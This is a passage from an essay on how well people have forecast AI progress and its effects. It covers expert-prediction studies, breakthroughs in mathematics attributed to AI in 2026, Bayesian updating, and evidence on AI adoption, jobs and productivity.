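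Four years later Katja Grace, who went on to lead the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, noticed that the public version of the data had no column for whether someone was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traces the mistake to a column labeled "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction. The column had exactly 62 entries and apparently marked the predictions that relied on an expert's unexplained judgment. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and an outsider who quoted a researcher could count as an expert.

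Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each counted as an expert at least once and as a non-expert at least once, depending on how they had justified the date. Goertzel and Warwick, who spent their careers on intelligent machines, were among the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. The 2014 paper that graded Kurzweil used the same 95 predictions, so its finding that experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's is unreliable too.

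Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them. The new groups did differ:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small samples and show only what people predicted, not who was right. They do suggest that the answer depends largely on which experts are asked. People who believe AGI is close are more likely to spend their careers on it, so a panel of AGI researchers will lean toward early dates even if none of them has special foresight. The early dates look better now than they did in 2012, which supports the AGI researchers on timing. But the 95 predictions were only about when AGI would arrive, not about whether it would lead to outcomes such as war.

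## Allowing for breakthroughs

Extending a trend works until a discovery breaks it. Trends are also easier to learn from than breakthroughs, because forecasters can check their predictions against each year's figure. A breakthrough happens once, and the years before it can look the same whether it is one year away or fifty. De Garis thought very capable machines would have to wait for decades of discoveries about the brain, but engineers then made rapid progress by another route.

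### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of this difficulty can never go away. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. He defended the second premise almost as a point of logic, since people who could work out tomorrow's discoveries today would already have made them. Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of a Stone Age forecaster who cannot predict the invention of the wheel without explaining what a wheel is, and thereby inventing it.

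Popper was attacking theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of historical development. He still thought some social predictions were possible. An economist can predict how a shortage will affect prices, for example, because the prediction doesn't depend on anyone making a discovery.

The argument rules out forecasting the content of a discovery, but people can still forecast that one will come, or roughly when. Moore's law held for decades, although the next few doublings usually depended on techniques that nobody had worked out yet. Someone who extended the trend in 1975 would have got the transistor counts of 1995 about right without knowing how to make the chips.

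Popper's point is stronger for the consequences of a discovery, because what a discovery does to society usually depends on what the discovery is. A physicist in 1930 could reasonably have predicted a major advance in nuclear physics by 1940, but no government could have used that prediction to plan for the atomic bomb.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists in September 1933 that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists split atoms by firing particles at them, nearly all the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a way around the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction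 would keep itself going.

Szilard didn't know which element would do this, and the ones he tried didn't work. By late 1938 he was close to giving up. That December, chemists in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium, and four years later a reactor in Chicago was running on a chain reaction. Szilard had seen that atomic power was possible before he knew much of how to produce it, but he couldn't have said when it would come. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but he mistakenly treated them as the only ones.

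People retell this story because the optimist was right. Another optimist, the physicist Homi Bhabha, was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955 when he predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant was selling electricity.

### What forecasters expected from AI in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test case because mathematicians broadly agree on which problems are hard, and a proof is either valid or it isn't. But even great mathematicians can be badly wrong about when a problem will be solved. In a lecture around 1920, David Hilbert said he expected to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody there would see a proof of a conjecture about the number 2^√2. That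 conjecture was proved in 1930, Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

Forecasters in the XPT underestimated AI even on problems with known answers. AI's olympiad gold in 2025 surprised both the superforecasters and the experts, as did its scores on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had put the chances of those test scores at 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts had put them at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

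Forecasters expected unsolved problems to take much longer. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey of AI researchers about such milestones. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054.

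The LEAP panel answered a similar question in the summer of 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A quarter put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

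### The autumn of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, proves that it can. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

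Even the people running the project didn't expect this a week earlier. They began on September 1 because of a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumor exaggerated work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used AI to solve a related problem about frictionless fluids. OpenAI set its agents on every open Millennium problem anyway. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

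Specialists in fluid dynamics had more warning. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had shown that the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down if the force pushing the fluid is irregular enough. The main remaining step was to get a breakdown with a smooth force. Part of the method had therefore already been published, and someone who followed both this small field and AI could reasonably have given the problem better odds than most of the panel did.

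The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. It holds that a certain infinite set of points, called zeros, all lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that "there is no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself. Even a proven share of 100% would allow exceptions, provided they made up a vanishingly small fraction of the zeros.

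About three months later, on November 20, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's on November 20.

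Maynard may well have been right about the approaches he knew of, as Rutherford was. But a reader who took Maynard's remark as a forecast that the proof was far away would have made the same mistake Rutherford did.

### What each question asked

Whether these results make the forecasts wrong depends on the wording.

| Question | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened |
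| AI could solve a problem of Millennium rank | Median date about 2054 | Happened |
| AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps, and the Clay Institute accepts the solution by the end of 2027 | 7% (Todd) | Almost certain to fail |
| The same by the end of 2030 | About 20% (experts and superforecasters) | Open, looks likely |
| AI working independently solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median date December 2035 (Metaculus) | Open |

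The survey of AI researchers had the loosest wording. In the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. If the 2024 edition used the same definition, the researchers' date of 2054 was wrong by almost three decades. Each respondent in 2023 saw only four of the 39 tasks, so that date may come from fewer than 200 people.

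LEAP's question is much stricter. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, noticed that "solved" means the Clay Institute has accepted the solution. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. A "yes" by the end of 2027 therefore needed a solution to be published by the end of 2025, and Mayland gave that a 2% chance.

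Todd calls his own 7% "woefully off". If he was answering LEAP's question, as seems likely, he will get an excellent Brier score of about 0.005. Someone who foresaw everything that happened in 2026 but answered 95% without reading the rules would score 0.90.

The last row of the table comes from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters. It could be hard to judge whether a system operated "independently". OpenAI's staff chose the problems, told different groups of agents which version to attempt and passed useful ideas between groups. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account of Alpöge guiding Claude for months. Written versions of that proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, too many for any journal to review in the usual way.

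Low forecasts weren't always mistakes, either. In another Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked about a solution before July 2025. The community gave it a 1% chance, and the first such solution came 14 months after the deadline.

### Turning a probability into a yearly rate

LEAP's 20% was for the end of 2030, and the proofs arrived in 2026. To find how much probability the panel implicitly gave to such an early result, assume a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per year that something happens if it hasn't happened yet. If the rate is h, then:

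Chance within t years = 1 − e^(−ht)

From August 2025 to the end of 2030 is about 5.4 years. A 20% chance over that time gives h = −ln(0.8) / 5.4, or about 4% a year. The chance over the first 15 months, which end in November 2026, is then about 5%.

The Clay Institute's two-year wait changes this, because a solution has to appear by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. Panelists who knew the rule were therefore spreading their 20% over about 3.4 years, which makes the rate 6.6% a year and the chance for the first 15 months 8%. Mayland, who did know the rule, gave 40% for 2030, which works out at about 17% for the same 15 months. These figures also assume a constant rate, but anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put less of the probability in the first year and more in the later ones.

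The simplest base rate is 4% a year, since people solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years after the prizes began. Mayland thought this was too high because the problems had been around for about 100 years on average. Seven problems over 100 years is 700 problem-years with one solution, or about 0.9% a year across the six that were left. But the Clay Institute chose these problems in 2000 because they were unsolved, so none could have been solved before then, and the 25-year count is fairer. Both rates are for human mathematicians, however, and there were no past cases to show how fast a new kind of mathematician would work.

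### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose AI's score on a hard test doubles every six months, starting at 1.5%. After 18 months it is 12%, which still looks poor. After another 18 months it is 96%. Someone who saw the score go from 6% to 12% and expected six more points every six months would have forecast 30% for that date.

A score can't keep doubling past 100%, so it is better to extrapolate the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40% in December, a little over eight months later. That raised the odds from 0.23 to 0.67, a factor of 2.8. Another increase by the same factor would have brought the score to 65% by September 2026. It reached 94%, so progress sped up even on this scale. Extrapolating the odds would still have been much more accurate than the median LEAP expert's forecast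 of 75% by 2030, though the panel answered before the December score was available.

A nearly complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count as a solution, so AI could improve for years without solving any of the Millennium problems. Test scores were one of the few visible signs of that improvement. Todd had the scores, but he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

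### How far to update after a surprise

An event with a 5% chance happens one time in 20, so the Navier–Stokes proof alone doesn't show that the panel's estimate was bad. Two Millennium problems solved within three months are harder to explain by luck. At a constant 4% a year, the chance of two or more solutions in 15 months is about 1 in 800, so it is much more likely that the rate was wrong.

Bayes' rule shows how much a surprise should change a forecast. Imagine a forecaster in 2022 who sees two possibilities:

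- There is an 80% chance that AI will improve slowly at mathematics, which leaves a 2% chance of olympiad gold by July 2025.
- There is a 20% chance that it will improve fast, which makes the chance of gold 35%.

This forecaster gives AI a 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 35% = 8.6% chance of reaching gold, the same as the XPT's experts did. The fast case accounts for 7 of those 8.6 percentage points, so when AI reaches gold, the forecaster should raise the probability of the fast case from 20% to 7 / 8.6, or 81%.

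Suppose the forecaster also thinks that AI has a 1% chance of solving a Millennium problem in the next 15 months in the slow case and 15% in the fast case. The overall forecast should then rise from 3.8% to 12.4%, which is more than triple but still unlikely.

The correction is this large only because the forecaster already took fast progress seriously. Someone who had given it a 0.1% chance would give it less than 2% after the same surprise. For the same reason, a forecaster who is sure of one theory can stay wrong for a long time.

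Several surprises may also have one cause. Faster progress in language models probably drove all four of the XPT's AI results, so it is better to count them as one or two large surprises. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, but this overstates the failure because it assumes that the results were unrelated.

### Where forecasters expected too much

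A forecaster who expected breakthroughs everywhere would have done badly on the XPT's climate questions. Both groups had already expected far too much progress on carbon capture and on hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

The difference is probably in what has to happen after someone has a good idea. A better way of capturing carbon needs factories, cheap energy and customers, and each improvement has to wait for the next plant to be built. OpenAI's agents produced a checked proof less than five days after starting work. So it makes sense to apply the lesson from mathematics to other work that a computer can check quickly, such as much of programming, and to be slower about applying it to anything that requires construction or permits. Mayland's forecasts follow this pattern. He was twice as optimistic as the typical panelist about a Millennium problem being solved by 2030, but he expected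 driverless cars to provide only 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the median expert's 7.3%.

AI researchers have also been too hopeful about their own field. In 2016, an earlier edition of their survey asked when AI would manage 18 tasks. Grace and colleagues found that by 2023 the predicted dates had moved later for 15 of them. Respondents who remembered those disappointments had an understandable reason to be cautious in 2024.

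### Who saw it coming

Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Even earlier, at the beginning of 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, which later press reports suggested was Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it about 20 months after his remark. Mayland says the remark influenced his 40% more than anything else.

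Hassabis's forecast is fairly good evidence of insight, because it included a date that was nearly right. He also ran a lab working on such problems, so he knew things that most forecasters didn't. That advantage wouldn't help him much with a question outside his lab's work, and he had a commercial reason to sound hopeful.

Schmidt's success is weaker evidence. Todd reports no probability for the prediction, and so many prominent people were predicting dramatic progress that some were bound to be right. Schmidt's misses also count. In April 2025 he said the industry believed that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. A year later AI was writing a great deal of code, but most programmers still had jobs.

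## Getting from what machines can do to what society does

Schmidt's prediction about code was much more accurate than his prediction about programmers. A new capability changes society only after organizations adopt it and rearrange work around it, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how long that takes.

### Five links and who knows about them

The table follows one capability, reading medical scans, from a laboratory result to a change in the law.

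| Link | In radiology | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Software finds a tumor as reliably as a radiologist | AI researchers |
| Adoption | Hospitals buy the software and doctors use it | Managers, sellers, economists who study how technologies spread |
| Reorganized work | Hospitals change who reads which scans, or hire fewer people | Managers, radiologists, labor economists |
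| Measured effect | Pay, vacancies, waiting times or death rates change | Economists and statisticians |
| Political response | Governments change the rules on who may read a scan | Political scientists, lawyers, people in government |

De Garis's work on artificial brains made him an expert on the first row, but his prediction of war is mostly about the last one. Careful forecasters also find that row difficult. The State of AI Report scored its own 2018–2024 forecasts at 75% for adoption, products and company behavior, counting partial hits as half, and lower for dealmakers and governments.

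Economists can put rough numbers on the middle of the chain. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a framework by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which the gain in productivity depends on the share of the economy that AI affects and on how much it cuts costs there. Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that employers would find it profitable to use on 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. If costs fall by 14.4% on those tasks, then:

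Productivity gain = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.66% over ten years

An AI researcher's knowledge is mainly useful for estimating the 20%, the share of tasks AI could help with. If that share rose to 100% and the other two numbers stayed the same, the gain would still be only 3.3% over the decade. The other numbers would probably rise too, since a machine that capable would be worth using more often and would save more each time. But someone has to forecast them separately, and estimates of the overall gain vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu's result as about 0.07 percentage points a year, while researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity, a slightly different measure.

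### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten, a period that ended in the autumn of 2026.

The claim about capability soon began to come true. In 2017 a Stanford system outperformed a small group of radiologists at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. But most of these were designed to detect one or a few conditions, and their accuracy often fell at hospitals with different scanners or patients.

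The career advice was bad. A student who started medical school in the United States in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that vacancy rates for radiologists were at a record high, training programs were offering a record 1,208 places, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

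One study Mousa cites found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, taught, and talked to patients and other doctors. If software took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 64% as many hours of radiologists' work. But if doctors then ordered 56% more scans because results came back sooner, and the other work grew in proportion, hospitals would need as many hours as before. When hospitals switched from film to digital images, radiologists could similarly read scans faster, and doctors ordered many more of them. Some malpractice insurers also refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone.

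Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The correction is reasonable, and he was qualified to make the narrower claim. Demand for radiologists could still fall if AI learns to do the other 64% of the job, and the figures for 2025 can't rule that out.

### The 47% of jobs at high risk

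Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) is the source of the claim that 47% of American jobs are at high risk from computers. Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, first worked with AI specialists to judge whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments and applied it to 702 occupations, using data on how much dexterity, originality and social skill each one requires. Occupations employing 47% of workers had an estimated probability of automation above 70%.

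"The Future of Employment" (2013) estimated that computers could do about 47 percent of American jobs, "perhaps" within a decade or two, and stated that this was not a prediction of how many jobs would disappear. Many people repeated the number as a forecast of job losses. That forecast looks very wrong so far, because American employers had over 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013. The estimate of what computers could do can't be fully judged until 2033, when the two decades end.

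The results for particular occupations are mixed. Frey and Osborne gave bank tellers a 98% probability of automation, and the number of tellers fell by about a third in the following decade. They gave accountants 94%, but the number of accountants grew. Some of the lowest probabilities now look the least accurate. Software developers and writers each got about 4% because the model treated originality as a barrier to automation, but language models turned out to be good at writing and programming. So even the part that AI specialists were best placed to judge was partly wrong. The total was also very different when OECD researchers used another method in 2016. They looked at the tasks individual workers reported, rather than treating everyone in an occupation alike, and found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

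Newer "exposure" scores, which rate how much of a job AI could help with, better predict who uses it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that some of these scores explain about half of the variation in AI use between occupations. But the scores implied that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, and only 16.8% did, probably because they handle private records and mistakes can have serious consequences. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used it, about twice the predicted share. Within most occupations, some people use AI and most don't, so a worker's job is a poor guide to whether they use it.

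### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Those deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026. Whether he was right depends on whose code he meant, which he didn't specify.

He was about right for his own company. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and at some of its customers. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). But he was much too early for the industry as a whole. DX, a firm that measures the work of software teams at several hundred companies, put the share of code written by AI at about 22% in late 2025. The share has almost certainly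 risen a lot since then.

Even a precise figure for AI's share of new code can mislead readers about how many programmers have changed the way they work. In the St. Louis Fed's surveys, roughly 80% of computer programmers used AI at work. If everyone produced the same amount of code, AI's share of the total couldn't be much more than 80%. But people who use AI heavily produce far more code. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A small number of such teams could push AI's share above 90% while many programmers still worked the old way.

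The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show how many programmers a company needs. Amodei said in October 2025 that a company where AI writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers, because they supervise the AI and do the hardest 10%. He could see better than almost anyone what AI could do at Anthropic, and he erred mainly in applying that to companies that adopt new tools more slowly.

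### How economists get from capability to growth

The survey by Karger and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to separate these links. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour. Only a small fraction of the people they invited took part. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting the answers to correct for this had little effect on the results.

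Respondents gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, both overall and under three scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can do years of research in months or days and outperform every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory. Respondents were told that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

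The table shows the median forecasts for around 2050. For comparison, recent growth was about 2.4% a year, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work in January 2025, and the richest tenth of households owned 71.2% of the country's wealth in 2023.

| Group | Yearly growth, overall | Yearly growth if AI progress is rapid | Adults in the labor force, overall | Adults in the labor force if rapid | Wealth of the richest tenth if rapid |
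|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 80% |

By the economists' figures, rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies. There would also be about 10 million fewer jobs than under slow progress. Karger and colleagues get this number from the share of adults in the labor force, which is 55% in the rapid scenario and 59.2% in the slow one. The gap of 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million people, is 11 million, which they round down. They caution that the two scenarios may differ in ways other than AI, so the gap may not be entirely due to it.

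The median economist's range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7% a year, so the 3.5% forecast is very uncertain. Even so, no group's median comes close to the 30% annual growth that some theorists have discussed. Besides the slow spread of earlier inventions, the economists cited aging populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centers as limits on growth.

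The economists' disagreement about growth in 2030 was mostly about AI's effects, not its progress. The gap between the two is even wider for labor-force participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects made up 39.7% of the total variance and disagreement about progress made up 0.2%. Disagreement about AI progress accounted for no more than 0.5% of the variance in any outcome studied.

Economists can disagree widely about AI progress and still forecast similar growth. Suppose one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and another gives it 10%, but both expect growth of 3% if it happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. Their overall forecasts are 2.7% and 2.55%. If both expected 8% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, their forecasts would be 4.4% and 2.6%, and nearly all of that gap would come from their disagreement about AI. The low figure therefore reflects these economists' mostly shared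 belief that even rapid progress will change growth fairly little. If that belief is wrong, the speed of AI progress matters much more than the split suggests.

Another economist, Tom Cunningham, had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about AI itself. He may still be right about the people with the most extreme expectations. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have missed these people, whose expectations may exceed even the rapid scenario.

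METR found a similar pattern in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, though it had only eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. But they disagreed widely about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%, and a gap remained even when they assumed the faster progress. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder such effects.

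Economic forecasts are also a poor guide to the political response. In the economists' survey, the public and economists made fairly similar overall forecasts for growth and employment, but 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Someone who correctly predicted how many jobs AI would eliminate would still have to predict which group's preferred policy would be adopted.

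### What LEAP expects, and how much people use AI

LEAP's members have slightly raised their expectations of AI's overall impact. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, where AI would rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, from just below the level of electricity to just above it. The superforecasters' mean rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. One would expect forecasts to rise after a period of fast progress, but nobody can say yet whether the change made them more accurate.

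The panel expects AI to affect some parts of life far more than others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would make the main difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. Median forecasts of life satisfaction barely differed between scenarios. Respondents noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had changed it much.

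LEAP's forecast of AI use at work is one of the few forecasts of societal effects that people can already check. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market question based on the panel's survey, experts expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The St. Louis Fed had already measured 4.1% in November 2024, so the experts were in effect predicting no growth for 2025. The Fed's estimate for August 2025 was 5.7%.

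The estimates since then are a little noisy. TechInformed reports 5.2% for early 2026, while The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* shows an increase from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The share will reach about 12% by the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, or about 19% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. LEAP's 18% is close to the higher figure. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected 10.1%, which is below even the lower figure, though they started from a lower estimate for 2024.

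Businesses have predicted their own use of AI fairly well. Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compared what American businesses expected with what they reported six months later. Adoption was at first slower than expected, then faster, and recently about as expected. The average error was within two percentage points, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis summary *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. But only about a tenth of businesses used AI in mid-2025, so an error of two points would be large relative to actual use.

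Respondents to one survey overestimated how quickly using AI would shrink their workforce, even though they know their own organizations well. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. The share expecting cuts rose to 39% in the next group of respondents.

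### Will it be slow this time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products, and both from the long period in which people and institutions adapt. They argue that the last stage sets the pace, because organizations change at human speed however fast the models improve. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and engineers could redesign the building around the flow of work.

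Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety concerns to slow adoption, since hospitals, banks and courts can't use a system that is usually right but fails unpredictably. They distrust headline adoption figures because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user.

The St. Louis Fed's data support this last point. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it. But fewer than 3% of tasks had adoption rates above 50%, and none was above 70%. Most people with access to a very capable system used it for a few parts of their jobs.

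The first reason to expect faster change is that using AI requires little new equipment. A factory in 1900 had to buy motors and wiring to use electricity, while an office worker in 2026 can use AI by opening a web page. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of workers in professional, scientific and technical services who use AI on the job rose from 52% to 70% in a year. People who have used AI for at least six months also use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so use may deepen with experience. AI companies' revenue has also exceeded most forecasts, which suggests that customers find the systems useful.

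A better argument is that AI could do some of the adapting itself. Unlike a motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can rewrite a company's software to work with other agents. If an agent could do a whole job using the same email and documents as a person, an employer could replace that person without reorganizing much. New companies could also build around AI from the start and take customers from those that adapt slowly.

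If this argument is right, companies with hardly any staff should become very valuable, and people can check whether they do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will have reported valuations of $10 billion or more. If that happens early, it will be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

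So far they have been right about how deeply people use AI, and probably too pessimistic about how fast its use spreads. But most of the evidence comes from people using AI as an assistant. Systems that can finish a day's work alone are too new for anyone to know whether organizations will adopt them at the same pace.

### Jobs and output by late 2026

No large effect on total employment had appeared by late 2026. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States, but found no clear link between AI use and employment. It doesn't claim that AI caused the faster growth. In the spring, according to a press report that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market but had begun to take the possibility seriously.

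Young workers are the most likely exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at companies that had adopted AI, which is hard to explain if AI was the cause. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with up to a year of experience made up about 7% of new hires when LEAP surveyed its panel in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. Some panelists blamed AI and others blamed the wider economy.

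The small amount of time AI has saved so far would explain why its effect on output is hard to see. According to the FRED Blog's figures, which rely on workers' own estimates, the time saved by AI rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work hours in under two years. If workers had spent all of the extra time producing more, output per hour would have grown about a third of a percentage point a year faster. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons. The calculation leaves out work that people couldn't do before AI, such as the mathematical proofs of 2026, but little of that work has affected the economy yet.

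Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, based on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, found that AI was replacing people on some tasks, but notes that this need not mean replacing the workers. That fits what happened in radiology. Stable employment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how AGI would affect jobs, because AGI would leave workers far fewer tasks.

### Forecasts that change what happens

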